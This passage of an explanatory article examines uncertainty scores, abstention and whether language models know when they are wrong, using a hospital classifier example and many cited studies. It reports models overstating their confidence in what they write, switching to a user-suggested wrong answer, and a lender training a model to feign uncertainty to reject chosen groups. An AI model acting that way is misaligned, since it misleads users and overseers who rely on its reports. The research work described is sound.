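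*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining can widen accuracy gaps between groups while average accuracy improves. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), this happened when models relied on spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work for most of the training data but fail for some groups. A model that relies on them can be repeatedly confident and wrong about the same people.

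The 2020 study also found that abstaining can work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups before it abstains on any examples. The survey describes one way to achieve this, a training method called group distributionally robust optimization, which focuses on reducing the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error.

A hospital should therefore report each group's error rate before and after referral, and the share of that group's photographs referred. Even if error rates on the remaining photographs were equal, the burden could be unequal, for example if one group's patients had to wait for a doctor much more often. The 2020 study left the downsides of abstaining, and whether unequal coverage is fair, to future work.

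### When recognizing the type is enough

A score that reflects only the type of input can still be useful for choosing what to review. In the cataract example, a doctor who rechecks the 200 most uncertain photographs finds about 60 errors, compared with 32 in 200 chosen at random. Correcting an error helps the patient regardless of why the photograph was flagged.

The hospital could find the same 60 errors by sending the doctor 200 photographs of patients with cataracts. If the hospital already records cataracts, the uncertainty score saves no work. If it doesn't, or if the hard cases have no obvious feature in common, a score that finds them automatically may be useful.

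But such a score can't help the doctor choose among the hard cases. After the doctor has rechecked 200 blurred photographs, the other 300 still contain about 90 errors, and the score doesn't show which ones they are. The score's benefit also depends on the mix of cases. In a clinic where 90% of the patients have cataracts, its failure AUROC would fall from 0.76 to 0.56, even though the classifier and the score would be unchanged.

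## Why some errors carry low uncertainty, and what happens on new data

The hospital classifier made 16 of its 100 errors on the less uncertain half of the photographs. A doctor who rechecks only the more uncertain half will miss them.

Some confident errors would occur even with an ideal score. If a group's true probability of error is 1%, the classifier still gets about one photograph in 100 wrong, and no score could have identified which one. Other confident errors are counted as errors only because the recorded label is wrong. Confident errors with a common cause are the most worrying for the hospital, since they will keep recurring among photographs that nobody checks.

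### Mistakes that every pass or sample repeats

Dropout, ensembles and repeated sampling measure uncertainty only by how much the predictions disagree, so a mistake shared by all the predictions gets low uncertainty. Suppose dust on one camera's lens looks like a small bleed in the retina. Fifty dropout passes might all give about a 97% chance of disease, with a standard deviation close to zero. Training five networks wouldn't necessarily help, because all five would have learned what a bleed looks like from the same photographs.

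With sampled answers, whether an error carries low uncertainty depends on how often the model repeats it. If a language model gives the same wrong answer with probability q, ten independent samples all agree on it with probability q¹⁰. This is 3% for q = 0.7, 60% for q = 0.95 and 90% for q = 0.99. With 100 samples, the chance of complete agreement falls to 0.6% for q = 0.95, but only to 37% for q = 0.99.

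*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such self-consistent errors stay as common, or become more common, as language models get larger. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, summarizes that study's detection test, which drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all fifteen were wrong and had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Semantic entropy had a failure AUROC of 0.88 for other errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The definition almost guarantees a result like this, because fifteen answers with one meaning have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, so semantic entropy cannot rank a self-consistent error as more uncertain than a correct answer. A detector that also used a second model did better.

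Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make their wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can run with reasoning on or off. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, so differences between models can't explain the result. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For example, if a model gives six wrong answers to a problem, four of them "12" and two "15", the probability is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

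Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons (five problem sets and two model sizes). For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Reasoning also reduced errors, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. A model that reasons may therefore make fewer confident errors in total, even though disagreement is less likely to reveal each one.

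Switching on reasoning can even reverse how a score relates to errors. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability predicted correct answers when reasoning was off and errors when it was on, so changing this setting means repeating the whole check.

A commercial model can also have a high error rate when its agreement is high. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions when its agreement score was above 0.8. That number is rough because it comes from runs submitted by students on a course, with no record of the exact model versions.

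### Certain and wrong about a known answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge can't explain. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only questions that the model answers correctly six times out of six, once by default and five times with random sampling.
2. Ask each question again after some added text, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project.
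3. Collect the answers that are now wrong.
4. Count an error as certain if its certainty is above the threshold that best separates wrong answers from correct ones, using equal numbers of each.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Models with extra training to follow instructions were more certain of their errors. With the child's message, about 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was at least as certain of its errors as the version with 9 billion.

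When the certainties of wrong and correct answers overlap, any threshold leaves some errors on the wrong side, so these percentages alone aren't evidence of a special kind of error. Better evidence is that the same questions led to high-certainty errors under different added texts more often than chance would predict. For the basic Mistral model on trivia questions, 28% of the questions with a high-certainty error under either text had one under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

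The 10% to 40% figure is a share of errors on questions the model could answer, so it may not apply to all failures. The error rate among low-uncertainty answers is a different measure and can be much lower.

### A floor under the error rate

Even a few confident errors can be too many for a user who needs a very low error rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, and 60 of those are wrong. A user who accepts only these 400 answers still gets an error rate of 15%, and a stricter cut-off would reject every answer.

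Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such a floor with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system rejected nearly everything. When they set a cut-off on separate data to meet a strict error-rate target, the error rate on the test questions was well above that target.

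As a remedy, Phillips and colleagues added a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the language model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. On trivia questions, many of Qwen3-4B's answers had nearly zero entropy whether they were right or wrong, but the probe still gave them different scores. Its failure AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. With Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy did better, scoring 0.884 to the probe's 0.813. Combining the two generally worked better than entropy alone, although it didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the hardest medical questions. The probe needs labelled examples for training. The tests also covered only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the floor may differ in the strongest models of 2026.

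Token probabilities can miss errors in program code. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* describes two programs for a task that requires comparing every pair of items in a list. One program does this, while the other compares only neighbouring items. Both consist of ordinary-looking code, and the model gave them similar token probabilities. The probability of each successive token needn't reflect what the finished program does.

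The study tested 17 uncertainty scores on programs from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even the best score for each model and problem set predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70, and rejecting more programs sometimes lowered accuracy on the rest. Yet the models' internal activations differed between passing and failing programs. This analysis was exploratory, but like the results of Phillips and colleagues, it suggests that a network can contain information about its errors that the usual scores don't use.

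### How far a ranking falls short

A score that leaves out useful information ranks some cases in the wrong order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, try to separate this problem from other reasons accepted predictions are wrong. They start from a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct prediction before any error. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the perfect ordering is 100% accurate up to a coverage of a, and its accuracy is a / c at any higher coverage c. The gap is the perfect ordering's accuracy minus the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

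At 80% coverage, the hospital's classifier has an accuracy of 93.75% and the perfect ordering has 100%, so the gap is 6.25 percentage points. The average gap over all levels of coverage is the excess AURC. Rabanser and Papernot prove that, with high probability, the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Bayes noise | How often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted cases |
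| Approximation error | How much less accurate the actual classifier is than the best possible one on the accepted cases |
| Ranking error | Expected accuracy if the system accepted the cases most likely to be correct, minus expected accuracy on the cases it does accept |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a test set of n cases, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n |
| Residual error | Imperfect training, distribution shift and smaller effects such as tied scores |

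The printed formula for approximation error doesn't quite match its description. With two classes, the formula gives the difference between the probability that the label is correct and the probability of disease. A "healthy" label that is certainly correct would therefore count as a large error.

The terms also overlap, so their sum is an upper limit on the gap, not a breakdown of it. Suppose the classifier has a 2% chance of error on half the photographs and an 18% chance on the other half, and the uncertainty score is random. At 50% coverage, the error rate is 10%, and the gap is 10 points. The best possible score would accept only the easier half, with an error rate of 2%, so poor ranking accounts for 8 of those points. But Bayes noise and approximation error add up to 10 points, because together they include every expected error among the accepted photographs. The ranking term adds 8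 more, for a total of 18.

The decomposition is still useful for deciding what to fix. More careful labelling can reduce noise in the labels, and a better classifier can reduce approximation error. To reduce ranking error, the hospital has to change how the scores order the cases. Rescaling the scores without changing that order won't help, because the classifier would still handle the same photographs.

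Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, reports the average gap for three networks on CIFAR-100, using the highest softmax probability as the confidence score:

| Network | Original score | After temperature scaling | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

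For the small network, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but hardly changed the gap. Ensembles reduced the gap for all three networks. Some of that reduction may come from their higher accuracy, because the gap tends to shrink when a classifier makes fewer errors.

Accuracy also complicates Rabanser and Papernot's results for language models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap was 0.107 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the version with 12 billion, but accuracy also rose from 59.6% to 74.5%. A random ranking would have had gaps of about 0.31 and 0.22 at those accuracies. Both models' gaps were a little over a third of the random one, so the larger model didn't rank its errors better.

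On the easiest quarter of questions, the smaller model's gap was 0.018, compared with 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking has an expected gap of at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so the softmax probability was little better than chance on the noisiest questions. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to Bayes noise. But they chose the quarters by how well human and model answers agreed, which may also separate questions that models find easy from those they find hard.

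To find out whether a better ranking is possible, the hospital can train a second, small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. Rabanser and Papernot did this during training. On CIFAR-10, the second network improved little on the softmax probability. On CIFAR-100, it improved on the softmax probability considerably more, but improved little on an ensemble. They measured these improvements by squared error, which better calibration can reduce without improving the ranking. The hospital should therefore compare failure AUROCs on photographs held out from both networks.

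### When the failure rate changes

So far, the new cases have resembled the test cases. Suppose the hospital buys a different camera, and the failures in every group double to 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 22, 30, 40 and 60. The plot still rises, and the error rate in the most uncertain group is still three times the overall rate. The failure AUROC increases from 0.76 to 0.79.

But every error probability the hospital estimated from the old photographs is now half the true rate. A label marked with a 30% chance of error now has a 60% chance of being wrong. The hospital let the classifier handle the five least uncertain groups alone because their error rate was safely below 5%, but that rate is now 6.4%. Checking only the ranking again would not reveal the problem.

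Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap under shift, using images with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortion added at increasing severity, and tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. The gap grew as the shift became more severe, and they conclude that abstaining no longer isolates the easy cases. A wider gap isn't enough to show this, though it may be true. In the camera example, the gap at 80% coverage doubles to 12.5 points although the ranking is no worse. Rabanser connects the result to a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found evidence that many uncertainty measures get worse under distribution shift.

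Uncertainty can also respond to a change in the inputs, but too weakly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five language models on complete prompts and on versions that no longer specified what the question was about. The models declined to answer 34% of the incomplete prompts, usually by asking for clarification, compared with 2% of the complete ones. But the error rate among the answers they gave still rose from 39% to 52%. As a share of all prompts, wrong answers fell by only 4 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 28.

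### Fixed cut-offs or new groups

If the hospital divides each month's photographs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the most uncertain group always contains 10% of them, even if every score has gone up. If it keeps the old cut-off scores instead, the group sizes can change, and the hospital can see any change before anyone has checked the labels.

The most uncertain group originally started at a score of 0.31. Here are two ways in which a new camera could affect the photographs above that score (the numbers are invented):

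| | Share of photographs above 0.31 | Error rate above 0.31 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| New camera, uncertainty rises with the errors | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| New camera, uncertainty stays the same | 10% | 60% | 20% |

When uncertainty rises with the errors, the old table of probabilities still works, and more photographs fall into the groups with high error rates. Dividing the new photographs into equal-sized groups would hide this, because those with uncertainty above 0.31 would be spread over the top two groups. When errors rise but uncertainty stays the same, the increase can't be detected with fixed cut-offs until the photographs are labelled.

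The choice also affects the doctors' workload. If they review every photograph with uncertainty above 0.31, the number of reviews doubles in the second row of the table. If they always review the most uncertain 10%, their workload stays the same, but the classifier handles many photographs that it would previously have passed to a doctor.

Small changes in group size are normal. If the hospital chose the cut-off from 1,000 photographs and another 1,000 arrive from the same source, the number above the cut-off will usually be between about 74 and 126, because chance affects both the choice of the cut-off and the new count. A count of 200 would be a clear sign of change.

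Uncertainty can rise even when the cases are no harder. Rabanser shows that a dishonest lender could train a model to be less confident about chosen groups of people without making it less accurate, and then turn those people away as "uncertain".

### Monitoring with late or missing labels

Monthly counts of inputs with uncertainty scores above the old cut-offs give the earliest warning, because they require no labels. Rabanser and Papernot also recommend statistical tests that compare the features of new inputs with those of old ones. These tests might detect the new camera even if the uncertainty scores stayed the same, but the hospital couldn't use them to estimate how many more errors to expect.

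Calculating an error rate requires labels, and in many systems only the reviewed cases get them. If doctors review the 200 most uncertain of 1,000 photographs each month, they normally find about 50 errors. If errors doubled across all the photographs, the doctors would find about 100, and the hospital would notice at once. But they would learn nothing about the other 800 photographs, which contain the confident errors. Malware analysts would have the same problem with the detector in Herzog and colleagues' study whose most confident predictions were unusually unreliable.

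Doctors can fix this by also checking a random sample of the photographs they would otherwise skip. If they check 100 of the 800, each one represents eight photographs. Suppose they find 50 errors among the 200 uncertain photographs and 6 in the random sample. The estimated total is 50 + 8 × 6, or 98 errors in 1,000 photographs (9.8%). Pooling the checked photographs without this weighting would give 56 errors in 300, or 19%, because uncertain cases make up most of the pool.

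A monthly sample of 100 can detect a large change fairly quickly. Under normal conditions, about one month in 20 has 11 or more errors in the sample. If the error rate among the skipped photographs doubled, about 72% of months would. A smaller increase would take several months to show, so the hospital should also keep a running total. Doctors should check the sample without seeing the classifier's labels, which could influence their own.

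Late labels can make recent months look better than they were. If the classifier misses a disease, the hospital may find out only when the patient returns with symptoms, and many of those errors will be in the confident groups. The hospital should assign each error to the month the photograph was taken and compare months after the same waiting time. For example, it can compare the April errors known by the end of July with the May errors known by the end of August. It shouldn't update its table of probabilities from a month whose labels are still incomplete.

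The right response depends on what has changed. If more photographs are above the old cut-offs but each group's error rate is unchanged, the hospital needs more reviewers but can keep its table. If error rates have risen in every group, the ranking may still be useful, but the hospital has to estimate new probabilities and let the classifier handle fewer photographs in the meantime. If the increase is mainly among confident predictions, reviewing more of the uncertain ones won't catch the additional errors. Doctors should then check every photograph from the affected camera or clinic until someone finds the cause.

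## Whether a good result shows that the model knows when it is wrong

Suppose the hospital's supplier prints the plot of group error rates in a brochure, with the caption "Our classifier knows when it is wrong". The caption could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Failures are more common in uncertain groups | The group check, with enough failures to rule out chance |
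| The score gives a reliable probability of failure | Stated probabilities that match the error rates on new cases |
| The score rests on information about the model's own state that an outside observer lacks | A comparison with predictions of the same failures by an outsider |
| The model can use that information | An experiment in which the model abstains, hedges or checks its work more often when it would otherwise be wrong |

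The group check directly tests only the first claim. The claims get stronger down the table, but a later one can hold without an earlier one. For example, an uncertainty of 10% for every photograph can be a reliable probability even though it doesn't rank the photographs, and a model could sensibly decline questions that anyone can see are hard.

### Stated confidence in current language models

For many current language models, the confidence they state predicts their errors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time. It stated a confidence of at least 25% for 18.1% of its answers, and 76.2% of those were right, an error rate of about 24%. Its overall accuracy implies an error rate of about 96% on the rest.

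DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much worse on the same task, with an average stated confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%. Wrong names with a stated confidence of 80% or more made up 5.1% of all its answers. Even if all its correct answers also had a stated confidence of 80% or more, about half of its answers at that level were wrong.

Models also differ in how often they state high confidence. In *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on questions about satellite records, Gemini 3 Flash stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. Opus 5.5 did so in only 1.9% of its runs and was always right. If each of the 226 questions was run once, that is only about four answers, and getting all four right is compatible with a true error rate of 50%. The failure AUROC, which uses all the runs, was 0.79 for Opus 5.5, 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.67 for Gemini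 3 Flash.

Model size doesn't explain these differences well. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared 33 models on up to 1,500 exam questions from MMLU. Opus 4.6 had a failure AUROC of 0.81 and GPT-5.4 had 0.65, but GPT-oss-20B, a small open model, reached 0.79.

Some strong models are wrong much more often than their stated confidence implies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence between 90 and 100, averaging 98.5. If that confidence had been accurate, about 2 of the answers would have been wrong, but 21 were. Almost all its answers fell in that range, so a user also couldn't do much to rank them by how likely they were to be wrong.

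ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models three times on 200 multiple-choice questions. Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 with an accuracy of 76%. If it had stated 76% every time, its score would have been 0.182, so its confidence was informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.247 it would have got by always stating its accuracy of 55%.

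Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the calibrated-random baseline. Someone who guesses every answer and states 25% confidence would get that score, so it is an odd standard for a model that gets two thirds of the questions right. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, which is worse than the baseline but better than the 0.220 it would have scored by always stating its own accuracy.

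Some models output an answer probability instead. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used the probability that each model assigned to the option it chose. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate was 1.7% for JEV 1.13 and 10.8% for Solar Decide. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 10% of such answers, apart from chance variation.

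None of these results settles the third claim, because the questions themselves help predict which answers will be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The benchmark's human tester got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the mathematics, 56% of the questions about exact words in books and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone who knew only those four percentages, and gave the matching one as their confidence for each question, would have a Brier score of 0.157. The tester's score was 0.105, and stating 70.5% for every question would have scored 0.208. The type of question alone accounts for half of the tester's advantage over a constant.

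The same could be true of the satellite questions. Every model in *EarthRecord* was less confident and less accurate on questions that required a map.

### Who holds the information

Suppose an evaluator asks a language model twenty times when a bridge opened, and gets 1912 twelve times, 1913 five times and 1915 three times. The entropy of these answers is 1.35 bits, so the evaluator has a good reason to doubt the answer 1912. But a user who asks once and gets "1912" doesn't see that variation, and the model has no access to the other nineteen answers when it writes that one. Repeated sampling can therefore show an evaluator that an answer is unreliable without showing that the model knows it is.

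A good result with semantic entropy, or another score based on agreement, is therefore evidence about what an evaluator can learn from the model. Ou and colleagues list most agreement-based methods as needing only the model's outputs, so an evaluator can use them on a commercial model without access to its internals.

Answer probability comes more directly from the model, because the network computes it while producing a single answer, but the text the model writes may not reflect it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. The tested models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence calculated from their token probabilities, so a user reading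 the text would have seen much less doubt than an evaluator reading the probabilities.

An evaluator can train a probe on labelled failures to predict errors from the model's activations. This can show that the activations contain information about errors, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty without extra training. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately, and calculate the probability of "Yes" at every layer and every word of the question, before the model has written anything. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, the position that best separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't was in layer 27, not at the final output. They compared many positions, so some of the best position's lead is luck. The final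 output can be a weak guide, and for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) its AUROC was 0.65 on trivia and 0.53 on school mathematics.

Stated confidence is the only one of these scores that the model puts into words, and it is also the easiest to influence through the prompt. The *ConfidenceBench* prompt tells models that 25 means a random guess. On unknowable questions, the better models tended to state 25 even though they were right more than 25% of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers may partly reflect the prompt.

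A small model's stated confidence often carries almost no information about whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also reports that entropy calculated from a single pass separates errors from correct answers much better. The paper cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that activations encode calibration and stated confidence in perpendicular directions. If so, a model can contain a signal about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't follow.

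### Predicting one model's failures with another

To test the third claim, the tester predicts model A's failures in three ways: from A's own score, from a second model B that sees only the question and A's answer, and from simple features such as question type and answer length. All three predictions should use the same cases, and any that involve training should use the same amount of it. If A's own score has the highest AUROC for predicting failures, it may contain information that outsiders lack. If the three do equally well, the check has not shown privileged self-knowledge, because an outsider could have produced the same plot.

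Early work focused on A. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(True) and also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would know the answer. Later studies cite it for finding that models can estimate quite accurately whether they will get multiple-choice questions right. This finding supports the first two claims, while the paper's title suggests the third.

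Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the comparison with a second model. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own failures and each other's on MMLU, using about 10,000 questions for training and 3,500 for testing. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the answer. The failure AUROCs were:

| Predictor | Qwen's failures, question only | Llama's failures, question only | Qwen's failures, with answer | Llama's failures, with answer |
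|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted Llama's failures much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen more often knows the right answer and so can tell when an answer is wrong.

The question-only version removes most of that advantage. In that version, Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting both models' failures. To allow for one predictor being better in general, we can compare the average AUROC of the two self-predictions, 0.755, with that of the two cross-predictions, 0.743. With this many questions, a single AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the difference is too small to mean much. When the answers are visible, cross-prediction has the higher average, at 0.830 compared with 0.813 for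 self-prediction.

Training could have hidden some of a model's ability to predict its own failures, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without that training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of each model's failures, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.84, but its AUROC was lowest for its own failures. This is probably because a model that has learned something false will repeat it in an answer and then rate that answer as correct, while another model may not have learned the same mistake.

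They then trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models. It predicted the failures of Llama3-70B with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). P(True) had no training, so a fairer comparison is with Llama after training on its own record, which reached 0.788. The combined predictor also reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen in training, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. Much of what predicts one model's errors is apparently common to many models.

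#### Looking where models disagree

If model A's errors can be predicted as well from model B as from A itself, that doesn't prove that A has no private information about them. When the two models fail on mostly the same questions, anything in B that predicts B's failures will also predict A's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

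Researchers trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each model read a question. For each model, they compared a probe on its own activations with the best probe on another model's activations. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

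On these questions, a model's own activations did better for factual recall. In a version of the analysis that included a 32-billion-parameter model, the statistically significant advantages were between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. There was no such advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorized, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem by reading it.

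This is the best evidence here for the third claim, but it is weak. The percentages reported with those differences imply that the probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed questions, so they could barely predict which model would be right. Using only disputed questions also puts the probe on B's activations at a disadvantage. Whenever B is right on one of these questions, A is wrong, so a probe that picks up B's own signal of success will tend to predict A's correctness wrongly. The gap may therefore overstate how much A's activations add.

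#### Self-prediction of behaviour

Other studies of introspection test whether a model can predict what it will do, rather than whether it will be right. Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2025), trained models on records of their own behaviour. According to Ashuach and colleagues, these models predicted their own choices in hypothetical situations better than other models could, but often only in simple settings, and the advantage did not consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks.

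*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped another model predict the first model's behaviour more than explanations by a model from a different family that had given the same answers. This was true even when the model from the different family was stronger.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack self-knowledge. Models agree with various statements at similar rates, so a model can describe itself fairly well by describing a typical model. The paper therefore looks at how far a model's behaviour departs from the average of other models, because only predicting that difference requires knowledge of the particular model. The same objection applies to the group check. A tester could address it by checking whether A's score predicts A's failures after allowing for how many other models fail on each question.

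### Whether the model can use the information

Testing the fourth claim requires an experiment in which the model can act on its uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded its answer probabilities, calibrated using a separate set of questions, and then asked the original 1,000 again with a fifth option to abstain.

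GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. An increase of 0.1 in its earlier probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. This probability predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. Stated confidence also helped predict abstention, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probability did.

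Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. Its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. At that AUROC, an evaluator who kept the same number of questions, choosing those with the highest probabilities, could expect roughly 94% accuracy if the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed. So the model's abstentions followed its confidence, but they improved accuracy much less than a cut-off on answer probability could have. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when they all did.

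To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 questions on which the model strongly favored answering over abstaining and 25 on which it favored answering only weakly. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed 500 other questions. Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. At the strongest settings, abstention fell to 7.0% in one direction and rose to 66.5% in the other.

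This shows that something in the activations controls abstention. It is less certain that this is confidence, because the questions were chosen by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining. The difference may partly represent a general inclination to answer, and changing that inclination would change abstention regardless of the model's confidence.

In a final experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but not very precisely. When its answer probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction until they had tried 20 rewordings.

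The results also distinguish the third claim from the fourth. Kumaran and colleagues searched Gemma's activations for information about correctness that the two confidence measures did not capture, and what they found did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). They conclude that the decision to abstain is driven by internal confidence signals rather than by privileged access to whether the answer is correct.

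A model can also behave differently when it is uncertain without benefiting from it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled 50 or 100 answers per question from seven models. They then let each model answer a four-option version of the question and suggested a different, incorrect option. On average, the models switched to that option 11 to 28 percentage points more often when their earlier samples had disagreed, depending on the question set. GPT-5.4 switched on 5.5% of the economics questions where its samples all agreed and on 21.9% of the others.

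The measured entropy therefore reflects something that affects the model's later behaviour. But switching never led to the right answer here, and it needn't involve self-monitoring, because a small push is enough to change the model's choice when it only slightly prefers one option. Evidence for the fourth claim has to show that the model's response to uncertainty prevents errors, as abstaining or checking can. Neither will help when the model confidently repeats the same error in every sample.

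### Two meanings of "know"

Researchers use "know" in a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, a model knows when it is wrong if its uncertainty score has any usable link to its errors. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that models must "know when they are likely to be wrong", and test this by comparing stated confidence with accuracy, mainly using the Brier score. The strict sense requires the model to have access to its own state, control over its behaviour, or both. Ashuach and colleagues take the idea of access from philosophy, where some hold that people have a special way of knowing their own minds.

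By the loose standard, many current models know when they are wrong, and so does the hospital's classifier. The standard is useful for deciding whether to rely on a score, but it is too broad to support a claim about the model. If long answers are wrong more often, then answer length meets the standard too. And since Qwen2.5-72B predicts Llama3-70B's failures better than Llama does, the standard would imply that Qwen knows more about Llama's errors than Llama does.

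The requirement of access has little support so far beyond a small advantage on factual questions, and it may be too strict. A student who always does badly in geography can predict from her marks that she will fail the geography exam, and her teacher can make the same prediction from the same marks. Most people would still say that the student knows she will fail. The teacher's equally good prediction only shows that the student didn't need introspection to find out.

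Control doesn't depend on where the information comes from, so the student could meet that requirement by studying more geography. Kumaran and colleagues provide some evidence that language models meet it too, but GPT-4o's accuracy improved only slightly, which shows that the control can be weak. To support a claim of control, a tester should give the model the option to abstain, then report how many failures this removed and how many a simple cut-off on the score would have removed at the same coverage.

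The hospital's classifier doesn't meet the requirement. It attaches a label and a score to every photograph, and the hospital's own rule sends the uncertain ones to a doctor. If someone deleted that rule, the classifier would produce the same labels and scores, and the group check would give the same result.
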